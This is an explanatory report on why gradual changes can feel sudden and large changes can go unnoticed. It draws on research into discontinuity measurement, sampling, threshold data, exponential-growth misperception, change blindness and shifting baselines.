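# Subjective and objective discontinuity: when a gradual transition feels sudden, and when a large one goes unnoticed

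## What makes a change sudden, and for whom?

An aunt who visits once a year finds her nephew much changed since last summer. He is six centimetres taller, his face is less round and he talks differently. His parents, who see him every day, agree that he has grown but can't name a moment when he changed. The whole family accepts the pencil marks on the door frame, which rise by a few millimetres a month, but they disagree about whether the change was sudden.

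The word "sudden" has two senses in this disagreement. It can describe how fast a quantity, here the boy's height, changed compared with how it had been changing before, or whether a person experienced a break between the boy as he was and the boy as he is. A car crash is sudden in both senses, which may be why ordinary speech seldom separates them. But a smooth process can feel like a rupture to the people in it, and a large change can go unnoticed.

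### Suddenness in the measurements

An objective discontinuity is a jump in a stated measured quantity, large compared with that quantity's earlier rate of change, at a stated time scale. "Objective" means only that two people with the same data, time scale and idea of the earlier trend will reach the same verdict, though they may still have chosen the wrong quantity to look at.

People call several shapes of curve sudden, but only one of them is a jump. If x(t) is the quantity at time t, then in a jump x goes from a just before a date T to a + J just after it, without taking any value in between. A bank balance does this on payday.

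In a change of slope, the quantity rises by r₁ a year before T and by r₂ a year afterwards, so the line bends at T but does not break. For example, someone's annual pay rise might go from one per cent to five. The change makes almost no difference on the day itself, but over twenty years it will matter far more than a single bonus.

Steep but smooth growth has neither a gap nor a corner. The usual example is exponential growth, x(t) = x₀e^(gt), in which the quantity doubles at regular intervals. The proportional growth rate g is constant, so the equation contains no date at which growth "took off". But each doubling adds more than all the earlier ones combined, and people looking back often want to name such a date.

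Growth can be smooth right up to a finite-time singularity, a definite date at which the growing quantity becomes infinite. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, discusses the growth equation X′ = gX^φ, where the speed of growth depends on the amount X already reached and the exponent φ sets how strongly. When φ = 1, growth is exponential and X always stays finite, but when φ is above 1, X reaches a singularity. Suppose φ = 2 and X starts at 1, growing at first by 2 per cent a year. The solution is X = 1/(1 − t/50). The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5 and the next 6.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. An exponential with the same start reaches only about 2.7 by then. Yet the curve has no jump or corner at any date before year 50. No real quantity becomes infinite, but Sandberg argues that such models can describe growth well for a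 while, until factors left out of the equation take over.

To call a jump large one needs a unit. AI Impacts, a research project that went through the history of technology for evidence on how abruptly artificial intelligence might advance, counts in years. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the procedure: take the progress since the last data point, ask how many years it would have needed at the earlier rate, and subtract the years that really passed. For a steady earlier rate r, the size of the discontinuity is

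(x_new − x_old) / r − (t_new − t_old).

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. At the old rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large.

The measure usefully makes a cotton gin comparable with a bridge. But if nothing improves for a century and then the whole century's expected progress arrives in one day, the formula gives zero, because the jump has only caught up with the trend. People who had never seen the record move would be astonished. With yearly data, the definition above would also count the jump as sudden, because it is enormous compared with the zero rate of the preceding decades.

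### How the verdict depends on what one measures

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) applied the method to 38 historical trends, and the results depend heavily on which quantity is measured. The first nuclear weapons were a discontinuity of about seven thousand years in energy released per unit of weight, but they were not clearly progress at all in explosive power per unit of cost, although the evidence on cost is weak. Penicillin, which one would expect on any list of medical revolutions, produced no discontinuity of even ten years in American deaths from syphilis.

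How sudden a change looks depends just as much on the trend one assumes. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend based on the Royal Navy's largest warships. But the growth of those warships was closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises toward infinity by a finite date, and against that trend the ship was only 11 or 13 years early. For this reason, AI Impacts marks a discontinuity as "robust" only when a researcher judges it a clear departure from a well-formed trend. Of the 88 discontinuities of ten years or more in its collection, 20 met this standard. The project looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so even its robust cases are weak evidence of how common jumps are in general.

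Jumps and changes in slope often occur together, which makes it easy to attribute a sense of suddenness to the wrong one. In 1987 a new ceramic material raised the record temperature for superconductivity (carrying current without resistance) by 140 years' worth of progress at the previous rate. Around the same time, the rate of improvement rose from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year. The aircraft speed record had a smaller jump in 1956, worth 19 years of progress, but its yearly gain rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour. Anyone who remembers 1956 as the break in that record is probably remembering the change in slope.

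Whether a change looks sudden also depends on the scale used to measure it. When someone switches off an old filament lamp, the room seems to go dark at once, but a fast enough light meter records a smooth decline as the wire cools. On a much longer timescale, Pesce's 2026 essay *Peri-Singular* points to mass extinctions that look nearly instantaneous in the rocks but took tens of thousands to millions of years. He calls the apparent suddenness "an artifact of the sampling rate". The vertical scale matters too, since exponential growth that rises steeply on an ordinary chart is a straight line on a logarithmic one. Sandberg describes the opposite case, in which a machine ability rises in a straight line but seems to leap because observers hardly notice differences far below the human level.

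### The sampling interval

Pesce's remark about the rocks holds for any record with gaps in it. The sampling interval is the time between two successive observations of a changing quantity. Suppose a man's weight is steady at 80 kilograms, falls evenly to 74 over six weeks, and then stays there. If he weighs himself every week, about six readings fall within the loss and he can see it happening. If he weighs himself every two months, at most one reading falls within it, and there is roughly a three in ten chance that none does. If he weighs himself once a year, the chance that a reading falls within the loss is 42 days in 365, or about one in nine. Otherwise his record goes from 80 to 74 with nothing between, and he will usually read it as a sudden drop. In general, the expected number of intermediate values is the length of the change divided by the sampling interval. When the interval is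 longer than the change, the record can't distinguish a change that took a month from one that took an afternoon.

What the record seems to show then depends on how someone fills the gap. Someone who compares only before and after sees a step, while someone who draws a straight line between the two readings sees a gentle, year-long decline, which is just as wrong. Adolph, Robinson and colleagues (2008) make the same point about research on infants in *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?* Sparse observation makes change in a continuous quantity, such as height, look smooth, and makes change in an either-or quantity, such as whether a baby can stand, look like a single switch. In *Sampling Development*, Adolph and Robinson (2011) report that, of the skills that had really come and gone from day to day, 51 per cent looked like steps under weekly sampling and 91 per cent did under monthly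 sampling.

Sound engineers avoid such errors by following the Nyquist–Shannon theorem and sampling more than twice as often as the fastest vibration they want to recover. This helps only when they know in advance how fast that vibration is. Nobody knows beforehand how fast a one-off change in a life or a society will be, and Adolph and Robinson admit that researchers need the data to decide how often to collect it.

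The aunt sees the child once a year, while the parents see the child every day. This difference in sampling interval explains why she cannot see the growth happening, but not why the parents, with hundreds of times more observations, aren't struck by six centimetres of growth. (Growth is also less smooth than the marks on the door frame suggest, since infants measured daily grow in spurts separated by days or weeks of no growth.) The sampling interval limits what people can detect, but they may not notice everything they could detect.

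### Suddenness in experience

A subjective discontinuity is a person's experience or judgement that a break separates before from after. Such a judgement always depends on a standpoint, which may be that of the participant at the time, the participant looking back, or an outsider. The nephew may notice nothing special about the year in which he grew, then decide at thirty that his childhood ended that year, as his aunt had said all along. These judgements don't contradict one another, because they answer different questions. The outsider's view is not automatically objective, since the aunt's strong impression of the boy's growth is based on only two glimpses of it.

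The closest established counterpart to the distinction between subjective and objective discontinuity comes from sociological research on turning points in people's lives. Legewie and Tucci (2019), in *Conceptualizing Turning Points in Socio-economic Trajectories*, distinguish an evaluative approach, which counts whatever the person regards as a turning point, from a formal approach, which looks for a peak or trough in a measured series such as income. A third, case-holistic approach studies how circumstances, relationships and decisions combine in a single life. They criticize the first two because people name episodes that an outsider would think minor, while a peak in a curve may be part of a recurring cycle or may have meant nothing to the person. They also argue that a turning point can be identified only after enough time has passed to tell whether a new direction has set in, so on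 their view people are badly placed to judge at the time.

The way researchers ask also affects the answers. One team of life-course researchers asked people to list five turning points in their lives, and people named education, marriage and war. Legewie and Tucci avoided this question in their own interviews because they thought it would prime the answer. They asked for the life story first and waited to see whether any turning points came up. A turning point that someone mentions only when asked is weaker evidence of a felt break than one they volunteer.

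Reimer, in *Subjective and Objective Dimensions of Turning Points*, proposes using the term "turning point" only where there are both subjective and objective signs of relevant change. This is sensible for social workers who want to know which interventions redirect a life, but it would be a poor rule for studying suddenness because it excludes every case in which the two kinds of sign disagree. Reimer's own survey of the field includes such cases, quoting the sociologist John Clausen's finding that "subjective perceptions of discontinuity do not necessarily entail a change in direction." Some people named as a turning point a period in which their life had continued more strongly in the same direction. Also, a turning point in this literature is a change of direction, which appears on a chart as a corner in the line, so a search for jumps would miss it.

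Keeping the felt and the measured apart gives four combinations.

| | The measurements jump | The measurements change gradually |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone feels a break** | A power cut at night: the light in the room drops to nothing within a second | A newborn comes home and the older child looks suddenly big, though that child's height has risen over months |
| **Nobody feels a break** | A manufacturer cuts a chocolate bar from 100 to 90 grams between one batch and the next, and regular buyers notice nothing | Parents watch their child grow six centimetres in a year |

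Each entry holds for a particular quantity, time scale and standpoint, and changing any of these can move the example to another cell. For instance, the aunt would put the growing child in the top row.

Jordy Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 747 mothers with at least two children under six. Over 70 per cent said their previous youngest had seemed bigger after the new baby was born, according to the American radio station KNKX (2014). In a follow-up study, 77 mothers marked on a wall how tall they thought their child was, with the child out of sight. Science News' *Your youngest kid is three inches taller than you think* reports that parents substantially underestimate the height of whichever child is the youngest. This suggests that the older child seems bigger mainly because the mother stops underestimating their height when the baby is born, rather than because of the contrast with the newborn.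 The mothers surveyed were looking back, however, so their answers cannot show how abrupt the change seemed at the time.

The strongest claims about sudden change use the word "singularity", which comes from mathematics. There it means a point at which a function is undefined or stops behaving regularly, as 1/x does at zero. In discussions of technology, it means a supposed period in which machine intelligence makes change too fast or too deep for earlier expectations to hold. The literature appears to have no standard definition of a "subjective singularity" or an "objective singularity", so this report uses them as working terms for a felt break and a measured break on that scale.

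A technological singularity need not be a mathematical one. Templeton, in *We need a better word than "Singularity"* (2004), objects to the word because he expects the path through such a period to be continuous, like the emergence of language, which nobody could date to a particular second. Others expect an abrupt event. Sandberg counts nine meanings of "technological singularity", including accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and the point at which growth begins to slow. Only one of the nine involves progress becoming infinitely fast at a finite date, and he adds that few people, if any, find it plausible.

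## How can a smooth change feel like a jump?

A mother who brings home a newborn may find that her older child suddenly seems big. People also report a break in many smooth changes that come with no such event. Psychologists have evidence for three ways this can happen. People may see only the either-or results of a gradual change, expect steady growth from something that is speeding up, or see a person or thing cross the border between two categories.

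### Threshold outcomes

A threshold outcome either happens or doesn't, depending on whether a continuous quantity crosses a certain value. A winter may be slightly colder or warmer than the last, but skaters mostly care whether the lake freezes.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a lake freezes whenever the average winter temperature is below 0°C. Winters vary around their long-run mean with a standard deviation of 1 degree, so about two in three fall within a degree of it. The mean rises steadily from −1.5°C to +1.5°C over sixty years, or a twentieth of a degree a year. If m is the mean in a given year, the chance of a freeze is Φ(−m), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. This chance falls from 93 per cent at the start to 50 per cent after thirty years and 7 per cent at the end.

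The town has gone from skating nearly every winter to hardly ever skating, and a resident might well say that the ice "stopped". Yet the probability of a freeze falls smoothly, by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year at the start, two points a year in the middle, and two-thirds of a point again at the end. In any one winter the lake either freezes or doesn't, but the winters with and without ice are mixed together. On average, the lake freezes about 17 times in the first twenty winters, 10 times in the next twenty and 3 times in the last twenty.

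How close this comes to a real jump depends on how variable the weather is. With a standard deviation of a quarter of a degree, the chance of ice would fall from 98 to 2 per cent within twenty years. With no variation at all, the lake would freeze every winter for thirty years and then never again. The freeze record would then contain an objective discontinuity although the temperature record had none. (Some systems, unlike this lake, really do tip.)

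In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues tested whether people see more change in ice than in temperature. They recruited 799 Americans online and told them about Townsville, a fictional town where people skate on the lake over the winter holidays. Some participants then saw a chart of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the others saw a chart of whether the lake had frozen in each of those winters. The researchers made 18 pairs of charts. Within each pair, temperature and freezing had the same correlation with year, between 0.1 and 0.7. They built both kinds of chart to show a constant rate of change, with no sudden shift.

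On a scale of 1 to 10, people who saw the lake chart rated climate change's effect on the town 7.5 on average, and people who saw the temperature chart rated it 6.6. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), reports this difference as 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.54. If the ratings followed bell curves, a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61 times in 100. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more (7.3 against 6.6), though only the temperature group had seen any temperatures. The researchers found the same effect on perceived impact in a replication with 440 people. They found it again with 301 people after adding a trend line to the temperature chart, so the temperature group had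 probably not just missed the trend.

In a second experiment, 398 people were asked directly about suddenness. In the lake group, 73 per cent said they saw a "changepoint", compared with 56 per cent in the temperature group. The lake group also agreed more closely on the date, with about half the variance in the years they picked. In both groups, people who saw a changepoint rated the effect of climate change higher than people who did not or weren't sure.

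Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers defined a changepoint as any point with a "pronounced deviation from the typical pattern", which could describe a single unusually warm winter, so people who answered yes may not have seen a break between two periods. The question may also have suggested the idea of a break, a concern Legewie and Tucci had about asking for turning points. People who already think the town has changed a lot may be more likely to identify a year when it happened, so the link between changepoints and perceived impact could run in either direction. But both groups answered the same question, so these problems don't easily explain the 17-point gap between them. More than half of the temperature group also found a break in a steady trend with some noise, so the either-or format seems to strengthen a tendency that people already have.

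To find out why, Liu and colleagues built a statistical model of an observer looking for a break. The model contains the assumption that the record follows one rule up to some year i and another rule afterwards. For each possible year it applies Bayes' rule:

P(break after year i | data) ∝ P(data | break after year i) × P(break after year i).

The last factor is the observer's belief, before seeing the data, about when the break occurred, and every year is assumed to be equally likely. For the lake, the rule is a chance of freezing that changes from θ₁ to θ₂ at the break. For temperature, the rule is a bell curve whose mean shifts from μ₁ to μ₂ while its variance σ² stays the same.

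The researchers ran the model on 30 pairs of gradually changing records. It concentrated its probability on fewer years for the lake records than for the temperature records, as the human participants had done. They think this is because the bell curve used for temperatures has a separate variance, which lets the model treat a slow drift as random scatter. A yes-or-no record has no separate variance, because the chance of freezing already determines how much scatter to expect. When they gave the model a variance 2.6 times smaller than the true one, it found sharper breaks in the temperatures too.

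The researchers call this model optimal and conclude that the illusion may be a property of gradual either-or data itself. However, the model has to place exactly one break, so it cannot represent the change as gradual, which it was. The model therefore helps explain why someone looking for a break finds one more easily in the ice data, but not why people look for breaks.

Matching the correlations also means that the temperature and freeze charts represent different climates. In the worked example above, temperature has a correlation of about 0.65 with the year, but freezing has one of only about 0.57, because a yes or no leaves out how cold the winter was. A temperature chart with the same correlation as a freeze chart therefore comes from a noisier climate. If people had compared two records of a single climate, the difference in their ratings might have been smaller.

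The third experiment comes closer to that comparison. Liu and colleagues showed 247 people either the freeze history or the winter temperatures of one of five real lakes, and the ratings were 7.76 for freeze history and 6.71 for temperature. But they chose the five lakes with the strongest trends in freezing and did not select for trends in temperature, so the freeze charts may have shown a clearer trend. It is fairly safe to conclude that people see more change in ice, but it is less clear how much more they would see if both charts described the same climate.

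People may also care more about skating than about temperature. To test this, the researchers showed 200 people the same either-or data, labeled "Froze" and "Did not freeze" or, less emotionally, "Below 29°F" and "Above 29°F". The emotional labels made some difference when the trend was unclear, but when it was clear, both groups saw about the same impact.

### Exponential growth and straight-line expectations

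The lake's temperature rises at a constant pace. When a process speeds up, it can take people by surprise without any threshold.

Suppose a patch of lilies doubles in area every day and fills a pond on day 30. On day 25 it covers one thirty-second of the pond, about 3 per cent. Someone who saw it grow from 1.6 to 3.1 per cent over the past day, and expects the same gain every day, will predict that it will take another 62 days to fill the pond, but it will take only five. Two days later the patch covers 12.5 per cent, and the same reasoning gives 14 days when only three are left. The forecast is wrong each time, although the patch has kept doubling every day.

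Exponential growth has no specific point at which it takes off, so when it seems to explode depends on when the patch becomes large enough to notice and on the size of the pond. In a pond four times as large, the same lilies would cover 3 per cent of the surface on day 27, and people would probably date the explosion two days later.

In the classic 1975 experiment on such expectations, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the start of an exponential series and asked them to continue it by intuition. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90 per cent of participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, give an example of such a series: 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 for the years 1971 to 1975. The best prediction for 1980 is 22,026, but someone who kept adding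 the last difference, 93, would predict 613.

In Wagenaar and Sagaria's model, people know that the series multiplies but use too small a multiplier, rather than simply drawing a straight line. If the true multiplier is e^b a year, people behave as if it were αe^(βb), where α is a general readiness to name large numbers and β is the share of the growth rate they take into account. For most participants, β was about 0.20 with numbers and only 0.04 with graphs. In the example, b is 1. If α is also 1, the model has people predicting about 403 from numbers and 181 from a graph.

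Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, defended a rival account, in which people extend a polynomial, a curve built from powers such as x² and x³. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, had already tested a prediction of this account, that seeing more points should lead to higher and better estimates if people fit the simplest polynomial through them. They gave 128 students three, five or seven points from the same stretch of growth. The students did worse with more points, and their estimates differed by a factor of about three between three points and seven. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. People extended straight lines accurately but underestimated noisy exponential growth, perhaps because they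 sometimes mistook it for a quadratic curve. On either account, people's expectations fall increasingly behind the actual growth.

The result with more points suggests that frequent sampling has a drawback, because it breaks a change into small differences. Wagenaar and Timmers suggest that people judge growth from a few of these differences, so a person who checks the pond every hour might be less prepared for day 30 than one who checks every few days. This is uncertain, because their analysis found that students who saw fewer points were no more sensitive to the growth rate, only more willing to name a large number.

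The description of a process also matters. Timmers and Wagenaar turned growing series into shrinking ones, such as square miles per person instead of people per square mile. About a quarter of the participants then extrapolated correctly. A shrinking series changes most at the start, where people can see the change, and it cannot go below zero.

In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). The estimates rose in nearly a straight line. Participants overestimated the number for the first three days and underestimated it for the last two, and they underestimated the growth over the whole period by 45.7 per cent.

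In a second study, the researchers warned some participants that many people wrongly imagine steady growth, and that cases were doubling every three days. These participants' estimates followed the true curve more closely, and they supported social distancing more. In a third study, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days ahead. Participants who worked out the answer in three-day steps gave final estimates 173 per cent higher than those who answered at once, and again supported distancing more. In earlier experiments, extrapolating year by year had not helped. The three-day steps probably worked better because each matched the doubling time, so people only had to double a number five times.

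People still underestimated exponential growth after the pandemic had made the public aware of it. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, an experiment run during the pandemic, 122 people extended epidemic curves. Their estimates were far too low, especially at a later stage of the epidemic and on an ordinary scale, but were nearly right on a logarithmic scale. Experience may help indirectly. Lammers and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that Israelis who had lived through the very high inflation of the early 1980s were more receptive to information that corrects the bias.

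Outside the laboratory, people who expect growth to slow down will sometimes be right. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, note that most or all real exponential processes run into limits, so an S-shaped curve may describe them better in the long run. This doesn't excuse the errors of participants whom Wagenaar and Timmers had told to assume uninhibited growth, or mistakes about last week's cases.

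A more serious gap is that none of these researchers asked whether the growth felt sudden. They measured expectations. A failed expectation could plausibly feel like a break, but they didn't test this. If people remember exponential growth as a nearly straight line, as the first coronavirus study suggests, the past should look less abrupt to them than it was. Straight-line thinking could therefore make the same growth shocking as it happens but unremarkable in hindsight.

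### Category judgements

A person can follow a change closely, forecast it well and still feel a break when something moves from one category to another. In *When Small Signs of Change Add Up*, the psychologist Ed O'Brien examines how people decide that such a move has happened, for example how many loveless nights mean a relationship is "officially" in trouble, or how many happy days mean a depression has "officially" passed. Moods and relationships fluctuate, so one bad night proves little. At some point, though, people stop treating the bad nights as noise and conclude that something has changed for good. A couple who saw yesterday's quarrel as part of a rough patch may decide today that their relationship is in trouble, even though today's quarrel was no worse.

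People conclude that something has changed sooner when the change is bad than when it is good. In a passage quoted by ArtsJournal, O'Brien and Klein write that "people demand less evidence to diagnose lasting decline than lasting improvement", and report finding this across many methods and contexts. For example, a manager might believe in a slump after three poor weeks but in a recovery only after six good ones. An employee whose work gets worse and then better at the same rate will seem to that manager to have collapsed early and recovered late.

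This asymmetry concerns when people see a lasting change, not how abrupt the change seems to them. Someone who recognizes a decline early has more time to watch the rest of it, and may even find it less sudden than someone who waited for more evidence.

Crossing a category border can also make a change seem larger. In six main experiments and several supplementary ones, with 2,880 participants in all, people judged a shift in someone else's opinion as greater when it went from negative to positive than when it was equally large but stayed on one side. On a scale from −5 to +5, for example, a move from −1 to +1 would seem bigger than a move from +2 to +4. The researchers propose that a change of side seems larger because people find it easier to detect and understand.

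People may give no credit for small improvements that stop short of a category boundary. O'Brien's *Losing Sight of Piecemeal Progress* reports fourteen experiments in which 10,556 adults made more than 20,000 choices about 25 issues. As people or organizations with a problem improved without fully reforming, participants increasingly dismissed them as "all the same". Participants took the shortfall as a sign that nobody was serious about changing, and they rewarded and invested in partial progress less than it deserved. They did not lump successes together in the way they lumped failures.

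Together, these findings suggest how a steady improvement could look like a step. Suppose a pupil goes from 20 marks to 45 and then to 55 in an exam with a pass mark of 50. The pupil still fails after gaining 25 marks, then passes after gaining 10 more. A parent who thinks in terms of passing and failing may overlook the first gain and remember a hopeless student who suddenly did well. The parent would probably notice a further rise from 55 to 80, though, because people do distinguish between degrees of success.

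That is an inference from separate experiments, and O'Brien's participants were doing something slightly different from perceiving change, since a person can know that 45 is better than 20 and still refuse to praise it. The serious-intent explanation also applies only to agents who could have tried harder, so it doesn't extend to lakes or lilies. When people act on such judgements, they may help cause a real jump, as when each new protester persuades others that a protest has become a movement.

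### What charts and vignettes can show

Most participants in these experiments spent a few minutes looking at charts, numbers or short descriptions. In Liu and colleagues' study, people saw data for eighty winters at once in a task that took about two minutes, whereas a resident experiences one winter a year and thinks about other things in between. The researchers acknowledge this limit and call for experiments that present the data in sequence.

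Unlike the reader of a chart, a resident doesn't know how the record will continue. In the last ten winters of the worked example, the lake still freezes about once on average, so nobody could tell from a single iceless winter that skating was over. A resident may spend ten or twenty years wondering about a change that looks like a break on the chart. Residents may also get used to conditions as they change, and barely notice the overall shift.

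Looking at a chart is not much like living through a change, but the experimenters know that their data contain no jump, which nobody knows about a real life. If people report a break in a record built to change at a constant rate, the break must come from how they read the record. This shows that a smooth change can produce a judgement of sudden change, though it doesn't show how often that happens outside the laboratory. Such judgements also matter in their own right, since people learn about many long changes from charts and headlines. People make them as outsiders or when looking back.

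The either-or format is also a natural one, because people remember whether they could skate and don't experience a sixty-year average. *Informing the Boiling Frog* traces the project partly to Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey, which had not frozen over for several years in a row. Liu, then an undergraduate, talked to long-term residents and searched the local newspaper archives. She found that skating there had declined starkly over the past century, and that people felt this as a loss. Their sense of loss shows that a threshold outcome can make a slow change matter to the people living with it. It doesn't show that the change felt sudden, since people can also grieve over something that went away slowly.

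Researchers could come closer to settling this with a small experiment that shows people Townsville's winters one at a time, asks after each whether the town's winters have changed for good, and shows the whole chart only at the end. If people's answers switched from no to yes over a winter or two, at about the date they later picked out on the chart, they would have perceived the break as the change happened. If they wavered for thirty winters and then confidently pointed to a single year, they would have added the break in hindsight.

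## How can a large change go unnoticed?

A boy who grows six centimetres in a year grows about a sixth of a millimetre a day, which is too little for any parent to see. But these small steps are only part of the reason his parents miss the change that his aunt notices.

### Steps below the threshold

The just noticeable difference is the smallest difference between two things that a person can reliably detect. Researchers measure it by presenting many pairs, such as two weights to lift, and finding the difference that people detect on a chosen share of trials, often three-quarters. For many quantities, it is roughly a fixed proportion of the starting value, a pattern known as Weber's law, so ten extra grams are easier to feel when added to 100 grams than to a kilogram.

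Suppose a person notices a step only if it exceeds 2 per cent. If a quantity grows by 1 per cent at a time, it can double in seventy steps without the person noticing any of them, because 1.01⁷⁰ is about 2.01. This works only if the person compares each value with the one just before, so that the reference state (the earlier condition with which a person compares the present) moves along with the quantity. Someone who kept comparing the present with the starting value would notice the change after two steps, because 1.01² is 1.0201, an increase of 2.01 per cent.

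Real thresholds are also less sharp than this, since people sometimes detect differences smaller than the just noticeable one. A person with a 5 per cent chance of detecting each step would have only about a 3 per cent chance of missing all seventy. But someone who noticed two or three tiny steps could hardly conclude that the quantity had doubled, and people also report steps that never happened.

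### Changes in full view

Even people who are looking for a change can miss one that is large enough to see. In *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000) showed people photographs of ordinary scenes and told them to find what was changing. For one group in the first experiment, an object such as a chimney faded into or out of the picture over 12 seconds. A second group saw the original picture for about 11 seconds, then a blank grey screen for a quarter of a second, then the altered picture. Everyone then clicked where they thought the change had happened.

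When the researchers swapped the two pictures instantly, with no blank screen, people found 97 per cent of the changes. They found only 64 per cent of the gradual changes and 57 per cent of those hidden by a blank screen, and the difference between the gradual and blank-screen results could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, something in the picture changed colour instead. People found 92 per cent of the instant changes, 41 per cent of those across a blank screen and 31 per cent of the gradual ones.

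The figure of 31 per cent probably includes some lucky guesses. Another group saw only one version of each picture and guessed what might change colour, and they were right 20 per cent of the time. If the searchers guessed equally well, they detected about 14 per cent of the gradual colour changes and 26 per cent of the interrupted ones.

People could see the gradual changes happening if they attended to the right spot, so the changes were not too faint to see. A slow fade apparently lacks the flicker that draws the eye to an instant swap. Simons and colleagues also found no reliable link between the size of the altered region and the chance that people would notice the change.

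The researchers speculate that people who watch for a gradual change expect it to draw their attention, so they don't try to memorize the picture, while people who expect a blank screen know they will have to remember what came before it. The evidence that gradual colour changes are harder to find than interrupted ones is weak, because each group had only 12 people and the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). The drop from 92 per cent to 31 per cent is much harder to attribute to chance.

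### A pull towards the recent past

In these experiments, people overlooked the change. They may also misperceive the changing thing itself, because what they saw a few seconds ago biases what they see now. Psychologists call this serial dependence.

Manassi and Whitney (2022), in *Illusion of visual stability through active perceptual serial dependence*, showed people online a 30-second film of a face that gradually aged. They asked how old the final, old face was only after the film had ended. The average answer was 20.2 years, compared with 25.5 from people who saw the same face without the film. The bias also worked in reverse. When the face in the film grew younger, people judged the final, young face to be 18.4, compared with 13 from people who saw only the young face. Each participant gave a single answer, so nobody could prepare for the question.

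Films that ended on a face from the middle of the age range still biased people's judgments toward the starting age. People judged this face to be 20.5 years old when they saw it alone, 19.1 after a film that started young, and 22.1 after one that started old. These shifts away from the middle show that people weren't simply answering with something in the middle of the ages they had seen. The bias was also one and a half times the just noticeable difference, the smallest change in the film that people could detect, so that limit can't account for all of it.

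The bias weakened when the face aged in a few large steps instead of continuously, even though both versions of the film had the same first and last faces. It was stronger when the researchers laid visual noise over the images, as they had for the ratings above. Without noise, the final face seemed to match one from 28 per cent of the way back towards the start of the film, compared with 42 to 48 per cent with noise.

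Manassi and Whitney say that people can misperceive a changing object as unchanging, but their results support a milder claim. The face's apparent age rose from 13 to 20, so people still registered more than half of the change, and the researchers did not ask them whether they had noticed the face ageing. Psychologists also dispute whether such biases arise in perception, in memory or in the decision about what to answer. Manassi, Murai and Whitney concede in *Serial dependence in visual perception* that the field has no agreed working definition of the effect.

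Such smoothing would be useful, because the image on the retina changes with every blink and shadow while most objects stay the same. In *Continuity fields enhance visual perception through positive serial dependence* (2024), Manassi and Whitney propose that it serves to keep perception stable, accurate and efficient. It would also make people underestimate slow changes that are real. But the longest gap Manassi and Whitney tested between the film and the final face was 15 seconds, so parents who see their son again each morning must be missing his growth for some other reason.

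### Years and generations

People can lose track of a change over months and years because they start comparing the present with a recent state instead of an older one, which makes the accumulated change look small. This is called a shifting baseline. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues looked for it in 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States (*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, 2019). They counted the posts about weather in each county and week, and compared the temperatures with those for the same place and week in the 1980s.

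People posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season. But where the same unusual cold returned year after year, the extra posts disappeared after about five years. Unusual heat in humid places seemed to lose its novelty even faster, though that estimate is less precise. The pattern suggests that people base their idea of normal weather on the weather of two to eight years ago, especially two to four years ago.

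A baseline like this can hide a steady trend indefinitely. The skating town's winters warm by 0.05 degrees a year. If the weather its residents think of as normal is on average four years old, each winter will seem 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 degrees warmer than normal. After sixty years the winters have warmed by 3 degrees, but the latest one still seems only 0.2 degrees warmer than normal, which is far too little to stand out from the ordinary variation between winters. In general, a quantity that rises by r a year, seen against a baseline with an average age of L years, always looks rL above normal, however far it has risen.

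Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to climate projections for a future with very high emissions. Despite the large warming, about a quarter of the years in this century would seem cooler than expected.

People who have stopped remarking on extreme temperatures apparently still mind them. To test whether people had adapted, the researchers measured the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, and still did so after five to ten years of exposure.

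Posting is a rough measure of noticing. People may stop posting about mild winters because they are no longer news, but still remember how cold winters used to be. The posts also cover less than three years, so the researchers didn't follow anyone while their interest faded. They inferred the five-year figure by comparing places with different recent temperature histories. The study also covers only average temperatures, and the researchers expect people to get used to storms, fires and floods more slowly.

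Many changes take longer than a lifetime. In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described a "shifting baseline syndrome", in which each generation of scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal. Suppose three successive generations each see a bird population fall by 40 per cent. About 22 per cent of the original population remains (0.6³ = 0.216), but nobody has seen a loss of more than 40 per cent.

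Papworth and colleagues, in *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (2009), distinguish personal amnesia, in which people forget conditions they experienced themselves, from generational amnesia, in which younger people never knew those conditions. A man of seventy who grew up among flocks of sparrows, and now believes there were never many, has personal amnesia. His granddaughter, who has only ever seen a few sparrows, has generational amnesia. His old diary might be enough to correct him, while she would have to trust someone else's account.

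To diagnose either kind of amnesia, researchers need both interviews and independent evidence that the birds declined, because an old man who remembers huge flocks may just be nostalgic. One of the researchers warns in Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* that time can distort individual and collective memories, and that nothing can replace long-term monitoring.

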